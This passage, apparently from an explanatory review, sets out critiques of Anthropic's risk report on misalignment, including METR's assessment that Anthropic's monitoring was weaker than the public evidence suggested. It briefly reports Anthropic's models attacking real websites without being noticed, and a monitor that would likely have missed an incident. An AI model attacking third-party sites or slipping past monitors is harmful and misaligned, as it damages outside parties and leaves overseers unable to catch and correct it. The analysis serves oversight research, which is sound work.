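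thezvi also objects that Anthropic failed to notice its models attacking real websites until the review prompted by OpenAI, and asks how it can be sure that it would notice something worse. Anthropic's argument is mainly about agents in internal use, and its monitoring covered these better than it covered evaluations. The objection is still strong against any general confidence that the company would notice, since Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident even if it had read the transcript.

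In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agree as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

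METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was reviewing it. Because METR's agreement depends mostly on what the models can't yet do, it gives little assurance about more capable ones. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own argument is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.
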